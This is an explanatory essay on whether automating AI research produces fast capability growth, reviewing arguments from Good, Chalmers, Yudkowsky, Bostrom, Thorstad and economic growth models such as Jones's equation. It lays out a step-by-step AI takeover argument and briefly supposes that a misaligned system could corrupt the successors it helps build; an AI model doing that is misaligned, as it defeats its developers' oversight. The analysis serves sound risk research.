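# Does automating AI research lead to rapid capability gain? A disputed premise in arguments about AI takeover

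## What do takeover arguments claim about automated AI research?

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the work of AI researchers and engineers. That work produces better AI, which can then do more of the work or do it better. This feedback loop has worried people at least since 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Many current arguments that AI could take over include a similar step, the claim that capabilities will rise very fast once AI systems do AI research. A takeover here means that AI systems, or a small group of people using them, gain lasting control over society against the will of most people.

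### Where AI progress comes from

AI systems improve because chip makers build better chips, AI companies spend more on chips, and researchers develop better software. Better chips and bigger budgets both increase compute, the computing power available for AI work. Software here means the data, algorithms, code and working methods that researchers can improve without buying more chips.

Compute and software have both grown quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Software progress is harder to observe. Researchers usually measure the software level, written A, by how little compute a developer needs to reach a given performance. If the requirement falls to a third, A has tripled. A common estimate is that A triples each year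 for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Estimates for the whole process of building a model range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. If compute and software multiply, as in many models of AI progress, a year of 4.5-fold growth in compute and threefold growth in A is equivalent to having 13.5 times as much compute with the old software.

The distinction matters to takeover arguments because the two feedback loops run at different speeds. A better chip designed with an AI system's help can't speed up research until a factory has made it and a data centre has installed it, which typically takes years. When an AI system finds a better training method, its developer can use the improved model in the next round of research almost at once. Chan, Winter and colleagues therefore concentrate on software in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*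 (2026). Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of the leading AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper's concern is a software intelligence explosion, in which better software on roughly fixed hardware compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

### What AI researchers do, and what they need computers for

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, asked eight AI researchers and engineers to describe their working days. Their work fell into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing the results, communicating, and studying other people's work. For example, a researcher might suspect that a change to a model's architecture will help it learn faster. She plans a test, writes and debugs the code, watches the training logs for faults, and then judges whether the result supports the idea or has a more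 mundane cause. Epoch AI, the research group that published the interviews, noted that forming hypotheses and planning are vital but seem to take up relatively little of a project's time. AI could therefore do most of the work, measured in hours, while people still make the decisions that determine how valuable that work is. Anthropic was in a similar position in mid-2026. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026), its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, but large gaps remained in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue.

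Research also uses compute, which falls into three categories. Training compute is used to make the models that a company goes on to use or sell. Experiment compute is used to test ideas, often through training runs whose results never reach a product. Inference compute is used to run finished models, for customers or for the company's own research. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite is that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

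If AI research were automated, inference compute would determine the size of the research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with perhaps a tenfold error in either direction, while today's leading companies employ thousands. OpenAI can generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. The estimate divides that by the roughly 500,000 tokens that models produced when attempting AI research tasks in one benchmark, in runs of up to eight hours, the length of a human working day. It assumes that AI systems of expert ability would cost about as much to run as current ones.

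Automated researchers would still have to share the compute available for experiments. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine every employee replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times faster than a human. The interviewers concluded that even with this 900-fold increase in research thinking, compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck. AI progress could therefore speed up by much less than 900-fold.

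### The takeover argument, step by step

Versions of the argument differ in detail, but a typical one runs as follows:

1. AI systems automate AI research.
2. AI progress then becomes very fast.
3. One AI system, or a few, come to exceed human abilities by a wide margin.
4. Safeguards, institutions and rival developers cannot keep up.
5. People lose control, either to the AI systems or to whoever commands them.

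The second step is the disputed premise. Someone can accept that AI will one day do all AI research and still expect safeguards to keep pace, if they think progress after automation will continue at roughly its present rate.

AI 2027, a well-known scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, gives dates for the chain. AI systems at the level of human experts automate AI research in early 2027, and AI is vastly superhuman by the end of that year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary by one of the scenario's authors, adds that the United States and China enter an arms race and both cut corners on safety. Chan and colleagues describe much the same chain, but as a possibility that deserves preparation rather than a forecast. They also give a reason for the last step that does not depend on speed alone. As people drop out of the research, they lose the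 opportunity and the expertise to notice faults, and a misaligned system (one whose aims differ from those its developers intended) could corrupt the successors it helps to build.

Speed matters most in the fourth step. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that an accelerating loop would probably speed up the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it, such as safety research or deliberation inside a company. Larger jumps between one model and the next would also deprive society of the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. And a fast loop would widen the gap between competitors. If the leader progressed at ten times today's pace, a rival three months behind would trail by two and a half years of progress at the current rate.

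### Five claims under one name

Writers often refer to the step from automation to speed as "recursive self-improvement". At least five claims go under that name:

- Contribution: AI systems contribute to AI research.
- Full automation: AI systems do all of it, with no human labour.
- One-time speed-up: the pace of progress rises, and the rise does not itself cause further rises.
- Self-sustaining acceleration: progress keeps getting faster while outside inputs, such as human labour and computing hardware, stay fixed.
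- Infinite growth: capability reaches infinity at a finite date.

Numbers make the claims about pace easier to tell apart. Suppose that the software level doubles every six months. A one-time threefold speed-up permanently shortens the doubling time to two months. Under self-sustaining acceleration, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If each takes 80% as long as the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 30 months, so the mathematical model reaches infinity at month 30. But if successive doublings take 6 months, then 3, 2, 1.5 and so on (six divided by the number of the doubling), the total time grows without limit, so progress accelerates forever without becoming infinite at any date. Ord shows that this intermediate kind of growth is a mathematical possibility that the usual models leave out. He also doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, since some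 limit would stop the process first.

Full automation also does not imply faster progress. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a survey of 28 publications since 1965, quotes a scale from the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines can just barely keep it producing without humans, and "supremacy" when removing the humans would raise productivity. A laboratory that dismissed its staff at adequacy would have fully automated AI research but would progress more slowly than before. Acceleration does not require full automation either, because the definition of self-sustaining acceleration holds human labour fixed, though not necessarily at zero.

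The term "recursive self-improvement" has no settled meaning, even among Anthropic and those reporting on it. In May 2026 the news outlet Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that Anthropic saw signs of AI "contributing to speeding up" AI research, and called that process recursive self-improvement. A month later Anthropic reserved the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, has since distinguished a "maximalist" version, the autonomous successor, from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI companies. In a note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for risk, two contributors to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* list people who apply the term to any feedback at all, including Elon Musk, and others who keep it for growth faster than exponential. Ord deliberately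 chooses the widest sense, which includes loops that fizzle out. Cunningham and colleagues stopped using it as a technical term and ask only whether acceleration is self-sustaining.

Related terms also vary in meaning. "Intelligence explosion" means infinite capability in finite time to Cunningham and colleagues, and years of progress within months to Chan and colleagues, so the two groups could agree on the facts and still disagree about whether there was an explosion. The acronym ASARA, for AI systems that automate AI research and development, first referred to systems able to replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, loosened it to systems that "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models, so as not to lead the 25 researchers they interviewed.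 All but two of the 25 were comfortable discussing an explosion as though it followed naturally from automating AI research. This shows what researchers take for granted, but it doesn't show that 23 of them endorsed the inference, least of all for systems that only contribute to AI development.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws a stricter distinction between AI assisting research and a sustained process in which each cycle's improvements add to the capacity for the next. It holds that growing AI participation does not demonstrate such a process. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) goes further and holds that sustained acceleration need not follow even when a system has measurably become better at making improvements over a few generations.

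*Recursive Self-Improvement*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, concludes that if a system can improve its own ability to make improvements, "each step will yield exponentially more improvements" than the last. But suppose a system's first redesign makes it 10% better at AI research, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on, halving each time. Every redesign improves the system's ability to improve, as the premise requires, yet the total gain never reaches 22%. The premise establishes that a feedback loop exists, but not that it is strong enough to support the conclusion. The loop's strength depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

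### How much speed the argument needs

The takeover argument requires automation to produce a large gain in capability too quickly for others to respond. The growth doesn't have to continue forever. A steep rise that lasted a year and then leveled off at some physical limit would still meet this requirement if it took AI systems far enough past human abilities.

Takeover arguments need more than a speed-up of unspecified size. If automation makes progress one and a half times as fast, three years of advances arrive in two, which leaves regulators less time, but they could still respond. Self-sustaining acceleration may not be fast enough either. If the first doubling of the software level takes six months and each later doubling takes 99% as long as the one before, progress accelerates, but ten doublings finish less than three months sooner than the five years they would take at a constant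 pace.

Chan and colleagues treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for a software intelligence explosion. In principle, a sudden twentyfold speed-up would be an exception, because it would deliver five years of progress in three months even if it faded straight afterwards. But AI companies are automating research piece by piece, which tends to spread any such jump over time, so self-sustaining acceleration seems the likelier route to a gain of that size.

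The time needed to respond depends on the threat and on who has to respond to it. Chan and colleagues note that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish, whereas defences against cyberattack are largely digital and might speed up along with the attacks. Defences against biological threats are harder to speed up. AI could hasten the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a vaccine still needs factories to make it and people to administer it, while a virus spreads by itself.

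The takeover argument also depends on which capabilities improve. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter in the wider economy, and they consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. Systems that became very good at making AI training cheaper, but little better at anything else, would satisfy the second step of the argument and leave the third unproved.

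## What reasons did the verbal arguments for a fast feedback loop give?

The earliest arguments asserted the fast loop without defending it. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, imagined having a good enough machine design a better one, and declared that an "explosion" would then "clearly occur". Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. He argued that such a machine "could design even better machines", because designing machines is an intellectual activity. He then concluded, without further argument, that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

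Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine implies that it could design better machines, but not that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. If the machine needed ten years to design a successor that was 1% better, and the successor needed eleven years to add another 1%, both would design better machines, as Good's premise requires, but there would be no explosion. In his passage, Good doesn't specify how large the improvements would be or how long they would take.

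A later argument did give a time. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), a philosopher's reconstruction of the debate, traces it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. If doubling the speed of computer chips takes their designers two years of thinking, then AI systems that run on the newest chips and design the next ones would take two years for the first doubling, one year for the second and six months for the third, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. The arithmetic is right, but the argument assumes that each doubling requires no more thought than the last and that nothing except thinking takes time, not even making the chips.

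### Chalmers's induction

Chalmers wanted to put Good's argument in a form that would show opponents exactly what they had to deny. It has three premises:

1. There will be AI, meaning a system at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is AI, there will soon after be AI+, a system more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon after be AI++, a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

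Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++. He qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", meaning unless a disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention stops systems from using their abilities. By "soon after" he means within decades, though he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable.

For the first premise, he argues that the brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to emulate, and that blind evolution has already produced human intelligence. He bases the second on the idea that developers can usually extend the method that produced an AI system. For example, someone who has built one by machine learning can improve the learning algorithm. Emulating a brain neuron by neuron is an exception, because a more faithful copy is no smarter than the original.

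The feedback loop is in the third premise, which Chalmers supports by mathematical induction. The first system that is more intelligent than its creator exceeds it by some amount, δ. If every system in the series can create a successor that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ, the series eventually reaches AI++. The one substantive assumption is what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a hundred steps were enough for superintelligence, the thesis would only have to hold for those hundred steps.

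Even if the thesis is true, the induction gives the number of generations needed to reach superintelligence, not the number of years. Suppose that superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence and that each system is 10% more intelligent than its maker. Getting there takes 49 generations, which is about four years at one generation a month and about a century at one every two years. To address the timing, Chalmers adds the premise that systems beyond human level will run on hardware much faster than the brain. That would shorten the thinking in each generation, but not necessarily the experiments or the training. Ord has since shown that in a loop with distinct generations, capability can't reach infinity in finite time if generation times shrink too slowly, however large the gains per generation.

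Chalmers considers diminishing returns, such as gains that halve with each generation, perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion, but he gives two reasons to doubt that they would occur. First, he argues that a 10% increase in the relevant abilities would probably lead to intellectual breakthroughs, which would make the next increase larger than 10%. Second, he writes that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet it allowed Turing to design a computer when the average person could design nothing important. Chalmers adds that even if returns did diminish, a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects as an explosion.

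Another philosopher, Thorstad (2024), points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the first reason restates the thesis, which leaves the Turing example as the only support. That example is a single data point from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Skeptics can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall. Thorstad also objects that the example switches between intelligence and design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and the computers he designed could not design anything. These objections seem logically right to me, and they leave the thesis unsupported rather than refuted. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers still treated the thesis as the key issue.

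### The evidence from human evolution

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) recast the proportionality thesis as a question about how much extra thinking power a system gains by using its thinking to improve itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called this quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment. He treated its size as an open problem and gave informal reasons for believing it is large.

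Yudkowsky argues that the speed of growth depends on the length of each cycle as well as the gain per cycle. His example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to 1.0006 further neutrons on average. Because some of those neutrons emerged only after a delay, the reaction took two minutes to double. Without the delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an investment that returns 0.1% an hour, continually reinvested, grows more than 6,000-fold in a year. For this reason, Yudkowsky expects an AI system to prefer quick improvements to its own code over slow improvements to chips.

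Yudkowsky describes three cases. If k is below 1, self-improvement fizzles out. If k is slightly above 1, AI systems add to growth much as human inventors do, and the world economy gradually speeds up. If k is far above 1 and the cycles are short, one system quickly outgrows everyone else. The reactor analogy does not illustrate self-sustaining acceleration, however, because a reactor's output doubles at regular intervals, however short, when k is constant and above 1.

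His main evidence for high returns is the evolution of human intelligence. The argument has four steps:

1. Natural selection worked on our ancestors' brains by the same blind method throughout, through mutation, recombination and selection.
2. Progress did not slow down. Brain size rose over time in roughly a straight line or somewhat faster, and no stage took ten times as long as the one before.
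3. Better brains made further improvement more worthwhile. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If extra thinking had been of little use, more efficient brains would have shrunk to save energy, but they grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's.
4. An AI system that improves itself applies its growing intelligence to the next improvement, which evolution could not do. It should therefore climb the same curve faster and faster.

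Yudkowsky supports the second step with population genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, which takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of size N. A mutation with a 3% advantage would take about 875 generations to spread through a population of half a million. If improvements to the brain had begun to bring much smaller advantages, most would have disappeared by chance and evolution would have stalled.

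If all this is correct, constant effort by natural selection produced roughly constant additions to intelligence. If an AI system's research effort is proportional to its intelligence, the additions become proportional to its intelligence too, and its intelligence grows exponentially with a constant doubling time. The fossil record is no guide to whether that time would be a week or a century. For the doubling time to shrink, research ability would have to rise more than in proportion to intelligence, or improvements would have to become easier. Yudkowsky attributes the steepening in the record to stronger selection on brains, not to improvements becoming easier. He does believe that the quality of minds matters far more than their number, since no number of chimpanzees can match a human's intellectual output. That would favour a shrinking doubling time, but he does not quantify this effect.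 The evolutionary evidence is therefore stronger against a fizzle than for an explosion.

The evolutionary record also doesn't account for the resources needed to test ideas. Yudkowsky cites an estimate that evolution went through 10^30 to 10^40 organisms before it reached humans, each a real-world trial of a design. What selection achieved with that many trials doesn't show what better thinking would achieve with limited compute for experiments. The record also stops at human intelligence. Yudkowsky answers that there is no known reason for the difficulty to rise sharply just above our level, and that people's poor mental arithmetic suggests plenty of room for improvement. He accepts that the curve for engineers could differ in shape from evolution's, though he would be astonished if engineers could build the equivalent of *Homo erectus* and then needed as long again to reach *Homo sapiens*.

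### One project or a whole economy

The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky had been arguing about the loop since late 2008, in a long series of blog posts and later in person. Hanson accepted that machine intelligence could make growth very fast. Yudkowsky reports Hanson's estimate that the world economy might come to double in somewhere between a month and a year. They disagreed about whether one AI system could produce most of its own improvement. As Yudkowsky reconstructs Hanson's argument, progress in computer science comes from so many contributors that each accounts for only a tiny fraction. A machine with human abilities would not change that, because it would join an economy full of other researchers, human and artificial, and would gain more by trading discoveries with them than by working alone.

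Yudkowsky's reply focused on whether improvements spread. China's economy was growing faster than Australia's, at about 8% a year compared with 3%, because a country that is behind can import knowledge others have already produced. Chimpanzees never caught up with our ancestors in this way, because human genetic improvements did not pass into the chimpanzee population. AI projects would resemble the two species if they kept their discoveries secret, or if their systems differed too much to use one another's improvements. Yudkowsky expected returns high enough for the leader to pull away in any case. He conceded that open-source chess programs had progressed faster by sharing their algorithms, which had made Hanson's scenario more credible to him.

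He also criticised Hanson for modelling growth through larger numbers of human-like minds while leaving out faster, larger and better-designed ones. Hanson answered that leaving a factor out of a formal model does not mean he considers it negligible. Neither side had a measurement of how much those factors would add.

In the takeover argument, Hanson's objection applies more to who would gain power than to whether progress would be fast. If improvements spread, a single system is less likely to dominate. But an economy that doubles every few months could still change faster than human institutions can adapt, and Yudkowsky notes that people might be left out of it entirely, because they can't install a machine's better algorithm in their own brains.

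### Effort against difficulty

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) splits the quantity Yudkowsky left open into two parts, optimization power and recalcitrance. The rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals the first divided by the second. Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for each unit of improvement. Bostrom considers it highly likely that the transition to superintelligence would take between minutes and years. He argues that optimization power will rise as the system begins contributing to its own improvement, and that recalcitrance may stay low.

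One of his calculations assumes that both are favourable. The builders alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months, and the system has just begun to contribute as much effort as they do. Its contribution then grows in proportion to its intelligence, while recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion. Intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. If recalcitrance instead stays constant, with the same starting rate, the first doubling takes about ten and a half months and later ones lengthen towards 18. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth settles to a fixed amount each month. All three cases contain a feedback loop in which smarter systems do more research, and they differ only in how difficult they assume further improvement becomes.

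Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance are mostly qualitative. Developers might quickly simplify the first emulated brain, train a system on far more text, or run it on more hardware. An ordinary system might also need only one more insight to become superintelligent, or a system might pass a threshold beyond which its general reasoning could take over its own improvement. Thorstad finds the first three reasons plausible but too modest to sustain an intelligence explosion. He argues that the other two restate the hope of an explosion without giving evidence for it.

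Bostrom uses the history of computing to argue for falling recalcitrance. If computing capacity doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort, each unit of improvement must have become easier. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant, since doubling chip density took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. But with a doubling every two years, transistor counts grew about three-million-fold over that period, so the research needed for each added transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. Even with this correction, Bostrom's equation would still give runaway growth if intelligence had kept pace with transistor counts.

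Thorstad's stronger objection is that intelligence did not keep pace with hardware. Transistor counts rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. The chess and Go results are weaker evidence than they look because players' ratings are on a logarithmic scale, so every 400 points multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten. Chalmers had already noted that an argument for an explosion can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first. The loop depends on how much research a system can do, which none of these measures captures.

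### Diminishing returns, bottlenecks and the replies

Thorstad argues more broadly that an extraordinary growth claim needs extraordinary evidence. Fast growth often levels off. A well-known 1960 model extrapolated human population growth to infinity in 2026, but the population is now a little over eight billion.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the remaining fish are warier and swim deeper. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Thorstad argues that this decline comes from the problems rather than the people working on them, so automating the research would not remove it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) likewise treats diminishing returns as the obstacle that an explosion has to overcome. But harder problems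 do not necessarily slow progress. In an AI feedback loop, each discovery also brings more or better researchers, and the rate of discovery rises if their number and skill grow faster than the problems get harder.

Bottlenecks also limit the loop. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest cannot be sped up, the whole runs only ten times faster. That limit would rule out an infinite explosion but not a decade of progress in a year, which could be enough for a takeover argument. The size of the remaining part, and whether AI systems can shrink it, therefore matter more than whether a bottleneck exists. The physical limits Thorstad cites, such as energy and the size of atoms, apply mainly to chips. Chalmers had already argued that known energy resources would probably last for many generations of AI systems.

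Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author answered recent philosophical critics in *rebooting the singularity*. They separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend. They support the strong version with a mathematical model and evidence from machine learning, which moves the dispute away from analogies. A reader of their summary objected to the assumption that doubling computing power doubles research effort, because copies of one AI researcher would share the same blind spots. The reply was that copies can specialise and learn new things, whereas a company that keeps hiring humans has to hire progressively less able people. Both effects are plausible, and the exchange did not establish which is larger.

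Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that automated researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He accepted that limited compute for experiments would prevent millions of them from speeding up research a millionfold, but thought they might use the available compute about ten times as effectively by choosing experiments better and making fewer mistakes. He also addressed the objection that new ideas get harder to find. He argued that automation would increase research effort far more than past progress had required, so it would be a strange coincidence if the growing difficulty exactly cancelled out the increase. The tenfold figure is central to his argument but is a judgement, and a large increase in effort could still produce a one-time speed-up that fades.

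Yudkowsky's later book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), makes a different, conditional claim that if anyone builds a superintelligent machine with methods like today's, everyone will die. A fast feedback loop is one way such a machine might come about, and it would leave less time to prevent the outcome. But the claim could be true even if human researchers took decades to build the machine without any help from AI.

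## When does AI improving AI speed up, and when does it fade?

Bostrom's equation divides effort by difficulty but doesn't specify how either changes as a system improves, so it allows for either an explosion or a near standstill. Economists who study innovation use a more specific equation, in which two numbers determine the outcome. A toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows the idea with simple arithmetic.

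The model starts with one automated researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to halve the computing power a researcher needs, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. The next halving takes more papers, because the easiest ideas have already been found. If it takes three, two researchers finish them in a month and a half. If every later halving needs one and a half times as many papers as the one before, each takes three-quarters as long as the last, and the workforce becomes infinite after eight months. But if the number of papers triples each time, from 2 to 6 to 18, the halvings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, and progress fades.

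Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but the workforce also doubles at each step. Steps therefore get shorter if each needs one and a half times as many papers as the last, and longer if each needs three times as many. If the number of papers needed exactly doubled, every step would take two months.

### The growth law

The economist Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that many theories of the time made a false prediction. They implied that an economy with more research would grow faster, and the record of the industrial economies contradicted this. Jones modified a leading model to fit the record, and recent work on AI borrows the equation at its centre:

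dA/dt = c · A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is the software level, and dA/dt is how much it rises per month. E is research effort, which grows when researchers become more numerous, faster or better. The constant c sets the overall pace. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is easier to interpret and is the form that Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, prefers for proportional improvements:

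growth rate of A = c · E^λ / A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more research is done in parallel. Doubling the research effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. Twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast if λ is 1, but only about 1.6 times as fast if λ is 0.7, perhaps because some of them duplicate each other's work. Economists often expect λ to be at most 1 for this reason, although Jones's equation allows any positive value.

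The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If the software level A doubles while effort stays the same, the growth rate falls by a factor of 2^β. When β is 1, the growth rate halves. A fixed team then adds the same amount to A every month, say from 100 to 110 to 120, so the percentage gain shrinks. When β is 2, the growth rate falls to a quarter, and the amount added each month also shrinks.

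If β is above 0, a team of constant size cannot keep A growing at a constant rate. Technologies have improved steadily under these conditions because research effort kept growing. In the long run, the equation implies that A grows λ/β times as fast as effort does. For example, if λ/β is 1.4 and effort grows by 10% a year, A grows by about 14% a year.

### Closing the loop

Once AI systems do all the research, better software increases research effort. Chan and colleagues assume that E is proportional to A, and they consider two ways this could happen. If an improvement halves the compute needed to run an automated researcher, the same chips can run twice as many. If it halves the compute needed for training, the company can train a more capable researcher instead. They assume that this gain in capability adds as much effort as a proportional increase in the number of researchers, which they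 admit is questionable.

In symbols, the assumption is E = kA, where k is a constant. Putting this into the growth law gives:

growth rate of A = c · (kA)^λ / A^β = c · k^λ · A^(λ−β)

Since c and k don't change, the exponent λ−β determines how the growth rate changes as the software improves. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises. If they are equal, A grows at a steady percentage rate. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. Researchers usually express this condition through the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. The growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r equals 1, and falls if r is below 1.

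Forethought defines r in words as the number of times software doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. The two definitions agree when λ is 1. In the toy model, r is about 1.7 when each step needs 1.5 times as many papers as the last, and about 0.63 when it needs three times as many.

Under the growth law, each time A doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ and the greater difficulty divides it by 2^β. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

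### How fast the loop would run

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates for three areas of AI research. They assume that the software level first doubles in 4.5 months, about the time software improvements have recently taken to double training efficiency. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2.64 and divides it by 2.01, for a net rise of 31%, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. The first five doublings take 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 and 1.5 months, or about 14 months, compared with 22.5 months at a constant pace. After about 17 months, the software level has risen about 370-fold and progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

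With λ = 0.7 and β = 1.0, each doubling takes 23% longer than the last. The first five take 4.5, 5.5, 6.8, 8.4 and 10.3 months, or about 36 months in all. Progress keeps slowing but never stops, because the equation has no upper limit.

The following cases all start with a doubling of 4.5 months:

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | First five doublings | Pace reaches ten times the start |
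|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 14 months | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 82% | 16 months | 23 months |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 22.5 months | never |
| 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 101% | 23 months | never |
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 123% | 36 months | never |

The 17-month result depends on an unusual value of λ. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas λ normally represents duplicated work, which has the opposite effect. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and progress would slow very slightly. That comparison may be too harsh, because changing λ alone also changes r. When software and research effort have both grown steadily, their growth rates determine only the ratio of λ to β. Someone who trusts the ratio of 1.39 but doubts that λ can exceed 1 would therefore need to lower β to 0.72 as well. Progress then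 still accelerates, but takes about 23 months to become ten times as fast.

r shows whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. The rate of acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β, which can vary even when their ratio stays the same.

The starting pace matters at least as much. Every duration in the table is proportional to the length of the first doubling. Chan and colleagues start from today's pace, although they expect full automation to bring a far larger workforce. Forethought guesses that this workforce would cut the first doubling to a month or two. If the first doubling took one month, the pace in the 17-month example would rise tenfold in less than four months.

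If the first doubling is fast enough, software can improve quickly for a while even when r is below 1. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7, the first doubling takes a month, and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in ten months. The accelerating loop, whose first doubling takes 4.5 months, needs 14 months to improve that much. Forethought compares the thirtyfold gain to a year of progress in today's leading systems, including gains from more and better hardware, but it would come when AI systems were already very capable. A large enough initial jump could therefore support a takeover argument even if r were below 1.

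The letter r stands for different quantities in different papers. Ord uses it for the exponent 1+λ−β, the power of A in the equation for dA/dt once E is proportional to A, rather than for the ratio λ/β. Both quantities have their threshold at 1, and they are almost equal when β is close to 1. With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, both round to 1.39. But with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the ratio is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.5.

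### Why the equation reaches infinity

In the 17-month example, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5 / (1 − 0.76), or about 19 months, at which point the software level becomes infinite. The growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before that date. It reaches twice its starting value when half of the 19 months remain, ten times when a tenth remain, and a hundred times when about six days remain.

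No real research process could follow this curve to the end. In those last six days, the software level would double in less than a day and a half, while large training runs today can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers must solve some problems in sequence and that hardware speed is limited. Ord compares the infinity to those in physics, where an infinite result often shows that a model has left something out and must fail before that point.

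An equation with an impossible end point might still describe the first year of automated AI research accurately. Exponential growth describes a young bacterial colony well, even though, as Jones notes, bacteria that kept doubling every twenty minutes would weigh as much as the Earth within two days.

The population model that Thorstad cites is a well-documented example of such a failure. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population spanning almost two thousand years. They assumed that more people would cooperate more effectively, and they found that the population's growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to its size. This is the same equation as for automated research, with λ−β of about 1. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7%, and it rose to infinity in late 2026.

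Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, found that a curve of this kind fits the data well from about 1700 to 2000, while the population grew roughly tenfold. After 2000 the population fell below the curve, and nothing in the equation had indicated when that would happen. Yakovenko now predicts a peak of about 8.2 billion around 2030.

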